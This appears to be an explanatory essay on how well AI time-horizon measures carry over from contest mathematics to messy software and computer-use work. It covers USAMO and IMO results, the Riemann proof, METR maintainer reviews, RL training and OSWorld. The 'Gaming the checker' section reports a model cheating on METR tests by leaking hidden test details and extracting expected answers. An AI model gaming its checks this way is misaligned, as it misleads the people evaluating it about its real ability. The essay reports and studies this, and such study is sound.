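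Leaked test problems probably help least with computer use. A system can get an AIME problem right just by recalling the answer, but even if it remembers how to delete cookies in a browser, it still has to find and click the right buttons. This difference may slightly widen the gap in time horizons between text-based tasks and computer use.

### Proofs of new contest problems

In 2025, results on a new olympiad exam suggested that models with high contest scores had a large weakness. Petrov and colleagues began testing reasoning models on the six USAMO 2025 problems within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experienced olympiad mathematicians graded each proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among models released before the exam, with 10.3 of 42 points. The best model released later scored 12.6, and seven of the eleven models scored below 5%.

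The low scores don't isolate the effect of contamination, because the exam was also harder than AIME and required a different kind of answer. Petrov and colleagues found that models often treated a pattern in a few small cases as a proof. Some also put a final answer in a box when the problem didn't require one, probably because they had been trained with rewards for final answers.

Models have since done much better on new olympiad problems.

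| Contest | System | Points out of 42 | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO, July 2025 | GPT-5 | 16 | Human experts, for MathArena |
| IMO, July 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 40 | Three language models, then human review, for MathArena |
| IMO, July 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots.note-3.0 | 42 each | The IMO's organisers, according to the companies |
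| IMO, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | Blind grading, for the software company Cline |

GPT-5 scored 16 points, the best result among six models in MathArena's own test, where each model chose its best proof from 32 attempts. OpenAI's experimental model scored much higher, but in an internal test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

Enterprise DNA (2026) reports MathArena scores on USAMO 2026 of 95.24% for GPT-5.4, 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6. The same three models first graded the proofs as a jury, which could have biased the results. Petrov and colleagues (2025) found that o4-mini, as a grader, gave answers from OpenAI models 41.3% more points than other answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that MathArena's team rewrote most of the marking schemes by hand and reviewed every USAMO solution after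 the jury had graded it, so this is the best-documented of the 2026 results.

The evidence for the two perfect AI scores at IMO 2026 comes more from company statements. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that, according to Xiaohongshu, the competition committee organised the grading and prohibited any human help, including choosing between several solutions. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished. Seven of the 666 students achieved a perfect score.

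Four more perfect scores have been reported, for systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, but the evidence for them is weaker. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), they came from a separate test by an investor at Menlo Ventures, graded by agents running on Claude. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) describes another unofficial test, in which an inexpensive open model passed the gold-medal threshold of 29 points.

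Leaving aside company claims, the best MathArena score on a new USAMO rose from about a quarter of the points in 2025 to 95% in 2026. Models may have seen similar problems, as human contestants have, but they can't have achieved the 2026 result by memorising solutions to the exam itself.

### Proofs of open problems

Unsolved problems are a stricter test, because the training data can't contain a finished solution unless experts have overlooked one. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. OpenAI cautioned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so 722 is not a count of verified theorems.

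On 6 October OpenAI also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calling it "a colossal shock". According to the article, AI systems had solved hundreds of open problems since September, and mathematicians still had thousands of pages of AI-generated proofs to examine.

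The best-known claim followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis itself. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model, in an announcement that thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He offered a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

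Even when software accepts every step of such a proof, someone has to confirm that the code states the right theorem. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard warned about this before the check was complete, although he put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 to 99%.

A day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reproduces parts of their joint statement. The two organisations ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the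 Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that the proof uses no unproven assumptions, and that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had missed the same fault.

The certificate covers only the classical Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge also claims the generalized version, which concerns a wider family of functions. On the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Understanding AI describes it as stronger than one OpenAI released in September. thezvi reports a later Anthropic proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. The joint statement on the Riemann Hypothesis is not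 evidence for any of these other claims.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi.

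Memory contributed methods to the proof rather than a finished answer. Alpöge says the argument descends from one by Stepanov that settled a related problem about function fields. Knowing such methods is part of mathematical skill. The only known rival is a draft of over 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. He had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, but it was still incomplete at that point, and thezvi describes it as a distinct approach.

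A model can also reuse published ideas without acknowledging them, which makes it harder to judge how much of a proof is new. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system solved six or seven of the test's ten problems. A mathematician complained that many citations were missing and said that in a human's work, "one might call it plagiarism."

The Riemann proof can't be converted into a time horizon. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and chose the initial direction, so the result doesn't measure what the model can do alone.

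## Well-posed problems and messy tasks

Even a contest problem that no model has seen before is easier to approach than most work, because its writers guarantee that a solution exists, that the problem statement gives all the necessary information, that only one answer is right, and that the solver can tell when the problem is solved. If agentic tasks lack these guarantees, they could be harder for AI systems than contest problems that take a person equally long.

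### A walk and a software request

The AIME problem about the woman who walks nine kilometres and stops at a coffee shop has all four guarantees. The stop is equally long on both outings, so the difference between four hours and two hours 24 minutes comes entirely from the walking. If the slower speed is s and the faster one s + 2, then 9/s − 9/(s + 2) = 1.6. This gives s = 2.5 km/h, so the slower walk takes 3.6 hours and the stop 24 minutes. At 3 km/h, the walk takes three hours and the whole outing 204 minutes. The solver can check the speed against both statements in the problem, and a fractional answer would reveal a mistake because AIME answers are whole numbers.

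METR's *Research Update* (2025) reproduces an ordinary request from stdlib-js, an open-source JavaScript library with about eight million lines of code. The request is for a function that takes an array-like object (a list, or something that behaves like one) and calls a user-supplied function once for each element. The request doesn't specify what the new function should return or how it should handle empty slots. The maintainer's version returns nothing and doesn't skip empty slots, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version returns the object and skips them. The maintainer's tests cover neither point, and METR's reviewer could not tell from the instructions which behaviour was right.

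The model's version also lacked adequate tests and documentation and broke the project's formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need 30 minutes to bring it up to standard.

| Guarantee | AIME problem | Software request |
|---|---|---|
| A solution exists | Yes, the authors have solved it | Very probably, since the library has a similar function |
| Everything needed is on the page | Yes | No, the project's standards are elsewhere in the repository |
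| One answer is right | Yes, 204 | No, at least two behaviours fit the wording |
| The solver knows when to stop | Yes, when the numbers satisfy both statements | Only partly, because passing one's own tests doesn't guarantee that a maintainer will accept the work |

Much office work is messier than this request. METR read all 18 requests in its study and judged that an agent could complete them without private knowledge. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes workplaces where people don't know which task needs doing, goals change during a project, and colleagues disagree about whether the result is good.

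Tests of agents offer most of the guarantees of a well-posed problem. Before using its original software tasks, METR had people complete each one at least once to confirm that the instructions were sufficient. OSWorld doesn't guarantee that a solution exists, but its impossible tasks can account for only about 8 percentage points of a system's score. Scripts grade the tasks in both collections. Messiness therefore can't explain much of the measured gap between text-based tasks and computer use. It matters more for the difference between scores on either kind of test and performance in ordinary work.

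### Sixteen kinds of messiness

Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks differ from real ones. Software scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None requires the system to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few require it to ration a scarce resource, and few are set up so that a single mistake does as much damage as a blunder in chess. The environment rarely changes unless the system acts on it.

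METR had two contractors and a researcher rate its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 yes-or-no factors to estimate how much such differences matter. A task's messiness score is the number of factors it has.

| Aspect of the task | Factors |
|---|---|
| Origin | Comes from real life and hasn't been simplified |
| Resources and mistakes | Uses a resource that can't be replenished; is hard to reset; makes an irreversible mistake fairly likely |
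| Surroundings | Change on their own; make it hard to tell what caused an effect; require real-time coordination; include opponents that exploit weak play |
| Scoring | Isn't fully automatic; uses criteria that the instructions don't state; requires a result that is useful for the implied purpose; gives no way to check an answer along the way |
| Knowledge | Requires finding out new information; involves an unusual situation |
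| The system itself | Requires it to modify itself or build its own tools; requires it to improve itself permanently |

The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. By comparison, Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each additional messiness factor lowered the average success rate by about 8.1 percentage points, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. For a model with a 50% success rate and a slope β of 0.6, an 8-point loss corresponds to a horizon about 30% shorter. Five additional factors would shorten the horizon by a factor of about 7 if the losses add up in log-odds, or about 14 if they add up in percentage points.

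These figures probably exaggerate the effect. METR chose factors that its staff expected to make tasks harder for current models, so a negative relationship was likely from the start. The estimate also can't be extended to very messy work. If each additional factor lowered the success rate by 8.1 percentage points, a model with a 50% success rate on an average METR task would have a rate below zero on a research paper.

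Transcripts of the agents' work show some of what goes wrong. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required agents to identify a hidden function using as few queries as possible. Agents had trouble judging whether their solutions were correct when they had no tests or other easy way to check. They also often failed to look for available information. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that documented a programming interface, but agents typically guessed the commands first and opened the file only after an error.

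Making a task messier can also help a model. In one HCAST task, the model has to find a fact in a collection of reports. METR gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the report was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without that phrase, it searched more broadly. This is only one task, but it shows that a change that slows people down doesn't always make a task harder for AI.

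### Witkin's criticism

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that these admissions undermine METR's main result. No model in the results he cites passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He thinks this figure should have been the headline, since METR regards those tasks as closer to real software engineering.

The 30% figure doesn't isolate the effect of messiness, because METR's messier tasks also tend to be longer. Kwa and colleagues found that, on tasks under an hour, the success rate in the messier half rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, so it must have reached at least 40%. The long tasks therefore probably account for much of the low overall figure.

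Witkin considers the human times an even bigger problem. METR recruited people mainly through its staff's professional networks and, by his calculation, had about three successful timings per task. He also objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work.

The bonuses should largely offset that incentive. By Witkin's account, people who succeeded received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person also received the full rate multiplied by that time. At $80 an hour and an average of two hours, the fastest person would earn $320 for one hour's work, the same as someone who succeeded in three hours. Kwa and colleagues report that the payments distorted behavior in a different way, by encouraging some people to guess or give up early so that they could move on to another task.

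An unrepresentative sample of participants affects the level of a horizon more than its growth. If METR's participants took twice as long as typical engineers on every task, all horizons would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that depends on task length can distort the trend. Kwa and colleagues saw this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked set of software issues. Its time estimates seemed much too short for the easiest issues. This made weak models' horizons too short, and the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period.

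Witkin also thinks contamination is more common in METR's suite than the headline results suggest. He identified 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks that METR used. Of those, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. METR's tasks may therefore be less protected from leaks than purpose-written tests usually are, although a public solution doesn't prove that a model has memorised it.

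METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. On its page of current estimates, it calls its tasks much "cleaner" than paid work and says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. In METR's review of the measure's limitations, a lead author of the original paper writes that many people overstate how precise the horizons are and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support, though he still stands by the core results.

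One reader replied to Witkin's essay on Transformer that the graph clearly contains some information, and suggested that critics write down concrete predictions of how far the results will generalise. Some of METR's later experiments come close to such a test, because they change how people judge the work while keeping the tasks the same.

### Passing the tests and finishing the job

An AIME problem requires only a correct number, so automatic scoring can check the whole answer. A software project needs more than working code. In August 2025, METR compared automatic scores with a full review on 18 requests from two open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing library. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each request, with an average of 1.3 hours.

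Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a basic scaffold, passed the maintainers' tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 requests and judged that a maintainer could not accept any of them, including the four that passed the tests, without substantial extra work.

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
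| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every attempt had at least three of these problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time maintainers had spent on the whole job. So the model's work had some value, even though it would count as a failure under an all-or-nothing standard.

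One failure from Hypothesis shows how a requirement can be implicit. A user asked for the library to generate examples for a type alias, which is a new name for an existing data type. A maintainer commented that the code could handle aliases much like a similar feature. Claude's version generated examples of the underlying type, as the user had suggested. It failed two tests because it ignored any rules that users had registered for the alias itself. The request didn't mention such rules, but the surrounding code handled them.

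With no successes in 15 reviews, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 18%. The reviewers were METR staff rather than the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards. A better scaffold or project-specific instructions might also have fixed many of the problems.

METR (2026) followed this with a larger study that used actual maintainers and SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI explains that in this benchmark, the system receives a description of an issue and the code from before it was fixed, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The scorer then runs tests that the patch should make pass and tests that passed before and should still pass.

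Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. They weren't told which patches came from AI. METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so their decisions were partly subjective. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

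After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue. The maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, so the study was more lenient than normal review in that respect.

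METR also converted both sets of results into horizons, using the benchmark's own estimates of how long each issue takes.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

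METR estimates that the overstatement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is roughly sevenfold. The exact ratios are uncertain because the issues cover a narrow range of lengths and many of the horizons are extrapolated. METR doesn't mention adjusting this calculation for the 68% baseline, so the maintainers' inconsistency may account for part of the difference.

The study may also underestimate how many patches maintainers would accept, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. In a small check, METR found that a valid patch had failed the tests on only one of 27 issues. But OpenAI's audit found faulty tests affecting at least 16% of the whole benchmark. If many acceptable patches failed because of those tests, the true gap between automatic scores and maintainers' decisions would be smaller.

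METR doesn't interpret the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, while a human developer normally revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and later models may produce cleaner code.

### Newcomers and maintainers

Maintainers also know things that aren't in the task description. They remember earlier bugs, know where things are in the code, and can judge whether their organisation wants a quick repair or a thorough one. Contestants don't need comparable inside knowledge to solve AIME problems.

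The human times in METR's suite come from people without this background. Kwa and colleagues give the individual times for four of the repository issues on which contractors were so much slower than maintainers:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a plotting step that stopped with a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
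| Correct the weighting in a statistical resampling | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, with changes still needed | 5.5 | 93 minutes |
| Part of a third issue, slightly altered for the contractor | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| Write simple comments in ten Python files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 88 minutes |

The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. In about 30 attempts, no model fully completed the comment-writing issue, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. The contractors seemed to struggle because they often didn't know the project's tools, while the models seemed to know the tools but struggle with the larger context of the codebase.

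On all four issues, the contractors needed between 64 and 93 minutes more than the maintainers (last column of the table), which looks like a roughly fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code. If that time doesn't grow with the task, 12 hours of contractor work would take a maintainer between ten and a half and eleven hours. Dividing a model's 12-hour horizon by 5 to 18, which gives between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours, would then understate how much of a maintainer's work the model can do.

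A few timings from SWE-bench Verified also suggest that unfamiliarity matters less on longer tasks. The benchmark's time estimates assume an engineer who has spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors took an average of 33 minutes on four issues in the easiest group, which had an assigned time of about four minutes. On two issues in the one-to-four-hour group, they took 132 minutes, compared with an assigned 120.

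These samples are tiny, and the overhead may not stay fixed for longer projects. Someone who spends a month on a product has to learn about its users, its history and the plans of other teams, as well as its code. The repository experiment tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which are much weaker than current models.

### Gaming the checker

Automatic scoring can also give a system credit for work it hasn't done. METR defines cheating in its suite as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Cheating is mainly a problem for agentic tests, because an agent can explore the computer where its work will be scored, while a system that answers an AIME question in the standard format can only return a number.

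In June 2026, METR (2026) could not get a reliable horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

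| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because it assumes that the model could not have completed the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding a flaw in the test. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and it could also make the model look better than it is if the model tends to cheat when it can't find an honest solution.

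According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

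The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a much wider range than the fourfold one that included both contests and software in mid-2025. A comparison between the two domains is therefore reliable only if someone has checked how the agents got their results. METR looks for suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. It also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

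### Level or growth rate

On present evidence, messiness substantially shortens time horizons, but its effect on how fast they grow is uncertain. The growth rate matters more for long-range forecasts. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. Halving the horizon would delay the arrival of a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, but a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. With the original doubling time, even a horizon one-seventh as long would delay it by only about 1.7 years.

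METR split its tasks into a messier half and a tidier half. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both halves, with no sign that progress on the messier tasks had stalled. This evidence covers only mild messiness, since even the messier half was much tidier than a research project.

The maintainers' reviews are weak evidence of slower growth. METR found that approval rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic scores (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, approval rates rose faster than automatic scores. Horizons computed from the same data were too noisy to show whether the doubling times differed.

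Growth could still be slower on real work if tasks become messier as they get longer. Lee expects unclear goals and dealings with other people to matter more once AI systems attempt projects of weeks or months. METR's own longer tasks are messier, so its fitted slope already includes some of this effect. But if each doubling of length added half a messiness factor more in real work than in METR's suite, and each factor lowered the log-odds of success by 0.33 (about 8 percentage points near a 50% success rate), the slope β would rise from 0.6 to about 0.76. Each doubling of the horizon on METR's tasks would then correspond to only about 0.79 of a doubling on real work, and a doubling time of four months would become about five. With a whole extra factor per doubling, it would be about six months. METR's data don't show which assumption is more accurate, because none of the tasks it rated had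 more than half of the 16 factors.

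## Too little training or a missing ability

Agents may do poorly at long or messy work because developers have given them little suitable practice. If this training gap is the cause, agents should catch up quickly in a weak area once developers have practice tasks for it that software can score. Alternatively, agents may lack an ability that more of the same practice won't give them. In that case, their scores should level off despite plenty of practice, or they should improve on the tasks they practise but stay weak at new ones.

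If agents only need more practice, a company can make progress in almost any field by building enough tasks that can be scored. A missing ability would limit that strategy until someone found a different training method. To tell which is true, researchers can check whether agents improve at work they haven't practised and whether they stay weak at work that is easy to score. These checks are more informative than a rising benchmark score alone, because developers may have trained on tasks very like the ones in the benchmark.

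### How models practise on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in detail in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a version called R1-Zero, training repeated four steps:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, for example 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key, or runs the submitted code on tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. (DeepSeek also rewarded the correct output format.)
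3. The training software compares each reward r with the group's average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each solution an advantage A = (r − mean) / SD.
4. It adjusts the model so that the text of solutions with a positive advantage becomes more likely and the text of the others less likely.

If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and its solutions became much longer as it learned to recheck its work and start again.

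If all 16 solutions to a problem pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 contain a success. The model therefore learns almost nothing from tasks far beyond its horizon, however many of them a developer has.

DeepSeek reported that it had not applied this training extensively to software engineering, because evaluating the results took too long. The finished R1 model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, up from 39.2% for the company's earlier V3 model. On SWE-bench Verified it scored only 49.2%, up from 42.0%. At a slope of 0.6, the first gain would lengthen a horizon about eightfold and the second about 1.4-fold. The model improved most where it had been trained most, which fits the explanation that software work has had too little training. But training on mathematics did little for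 software work, as one would expect if an ability were missing.

### The cost of a reward

A model has to finish an attempt before it gets a reward, so longer attempts produce fewer rewards for the same computation. If a contest solution takes 10,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) and an agent's run takes a million, a billion tokens will produce 100,000 checked solutions but only 1,000 checked runs. The agent's runs may also need a virtual machine, a slow set of tests or a website that takes time to respond.

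Ord made a more general version of this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A language model first learns by predicting the next token in existing text, and it gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, a pass or fail provides at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, for a whole attempt. It provides far less when the outcome is almost certain, for example 0.08 bits if the model passes 1% of the time. Ord estimated that the move to reinforcement learning reduced the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and a million. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the same problem as "sucking supervision through a straw" in an interview that October.

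Bits of information aren't equally useful, though. Unlike a test result, most of what a model can learn from web pages has nothing to do with repairing a program. Horizons also don't depend only on the number of rewards. If they did, contests would have been far ahead of software in mid-2025, when METR found their horizons in the same band. Public code, short programming exercises and existing tests probably made up for much of the difference in rewards. Computer use had less of this material, since few people publish recordings of their mouse movements.

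The cost of reinforcement learning may limit the growth of time horizons in all these fields. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's enlarged task suite, forecasts that horizons will grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing spending. Until then, developers can increase this training much faster than their total budgets.

Practice tasks have become cheap to make. *AgentSynth* (2025), which describes a way to generate computer-use tasks automatically, puts the human labour behind OSWorld at about 4.4 hours per task, which would cost between $9 and $110 depending on wages. Its automatic method cost about $0.60 per recorded run. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), AI agents wrote training tasks for other models, and each usable task cost between $4.81 and $27.69, including rejected attempts.

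At those prices, 100,000 tasks would cost about $0.5 million to $2.8 million. Trying each task 16 times would take 1.6 trillion tokens if each attempt used a million tokens, or 16 billion if each task needed only a 10,000-token answer. The quality of generated tasks is less certain than their price, because a faulty scorer can reward the wrong behaviour. But a developer can now afford to test the training-gap explanation in a new field.

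### OSWorld and its successor

Computer use is the clearest case of a weak area that developers then worked on. Misplaced mouse clicks accounted for most of the OSWorld failures that Xie and colleagues sampled, often after the agent had described the right steps. Clicking is unusually easy to train with automatic rewards, because a program can check each click against the button's location without waiting for the whole task to end. Scores rose quickly, as we would expect if missed clicks were the main obstacle.

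| Date | System | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, the best model in the original study | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | 22.0% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% |
| May 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |

The best systems therefore went from a sixth of the human score of about 72% to matching it in less than two years. Progress was still slower than some forecasters expected. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) predicted in May that the best score would exceed 85% by the end of the year.

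The test conditions changed along with the training. OSWorld's maintainers repaired many faulty tasks in July 2025, and the last three scores in the table come from the repaired version. Developers also allowed their agents far more than the original 15 steps, and they reported most of the scores themselves. The exact size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but these factors are unlikely to account for a sixfold rise. The series is good evidence against the idea that agents lacked some ability that short computer tasks require.

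The rise from 12.2% to 72.7% is weaker evidence of catching up with text-based work. At a slope of 0.6, it makes the horizon about 30 times as long, which means a doubling every four to five months. Software horizons were growing about as fast.

Results on OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, seem at first to suggest that agents are missing an ability. The best system fully completed only 20.6% of the benchmark's tasks, though GPT-5.4 had passed the human score on the original OSWorld three months earlier. If agents had learned to use computers in general, their skill should have carried over to the new tasks.

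However, longer tasks alone could produce a drop of this size. On METR's curve, a system that passes 75% of tasks of one length would pass 20.6% of tasks 17 times as long if the slope β is 0.6, or about four times as long if β is 1.2. The median OSWorld task takes a person under two minutes, so a new set whose tasks typically took half an hour, or about eight minutes at the steeper slope, would give the observed score even if skills carried over perfectly. Too little training could also explain the result, since developers had not yet had time to build practice tasks of the new kind. The first score on OSWorld 2.0 fits both explanations, and how quickly later systems improve on it will be more informative.

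### Does practice at mathematics carry over?

Huan, Li and colleagues directly tested whether gains in mathematics transfer to other tasks in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They compared more than 20 open models trained to reason, using tests of mathematics, science questions, programming, agent planning and following ordinary instructions. Most models that had improved at mathematics gained little elsewhere, and some had become worse at other tasks.

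These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics only, some by imitation of written solutions and others by reinforcement learning on checked answers. The copies trained by imitation often lost general skills. The copies trained by reinforcement learning improved both at mathematics and in other areas, and their internal representations changed less than those of the imitation-trained copies.

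The controlled result suggests that the poor transfer in many existing models came largely from how developers trained them. It counts against the strict missing-ability explanation, that verifiable rewards teach a model only the tasks it practises. It doesn't show that a model can learn to operate a computer by solving equations, because the planning tests were in text, and a model that reasons better about a spreadsheet can still click on the wrong cell.

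### Long software tasks with cheap checks

In 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described a gap within software almost as wide as the one between text and screens. His *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* considers software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need new ideas. He estimated that on 1 March the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, if they could spend about as much as a person would cost. That is around 20 times their horizon on METR's suite, whereas he had expected about four times.

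His explanation is that the model can check its own work as it goes. It writes a set of tests, runs its program, finds what fails, repairs it and repeats. Several copies can write tests independently, so a mistake in one set does less damage. The model still makes poor decisions, but few ruin the task, because a later test usually exposes them. If a system could always find and repair its mistakes, its horizon would have no upper limit.

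Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. With a scaffold he had written and an hour or two of written guidance, the agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program approached or beat a large commercial product in some respects and fell short in others. The code was low quality, and he had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to continue when they stopped too early.

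These are one researcher's estimates, and he did not identify the projects, so others can't repeat the test. He also estimated the 20-fold ratio by judgement rather than by fitting a curve. He expected the 90% horizon to be far shorter. A team could rebuild a large program by dividing its features among many people, so part of the work may be a collection of shorter tasks rather than a year of serial labour.

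Even so, Greenblatt's account helps separate the explanations, because he distinguishes two ways in which easy checking could matter. Developers can use a check to reward a model in training, and the model can use one to correct itself during a task. He sorted tasks into three groups:

| Can developers score it for training? | Can the model easily check itself while working? | Performance, according to Greenblatt |
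|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Far better than in the other two groups |
| Yes | No | Much weaker |
| Not easily | No | Somewhat weaker again |

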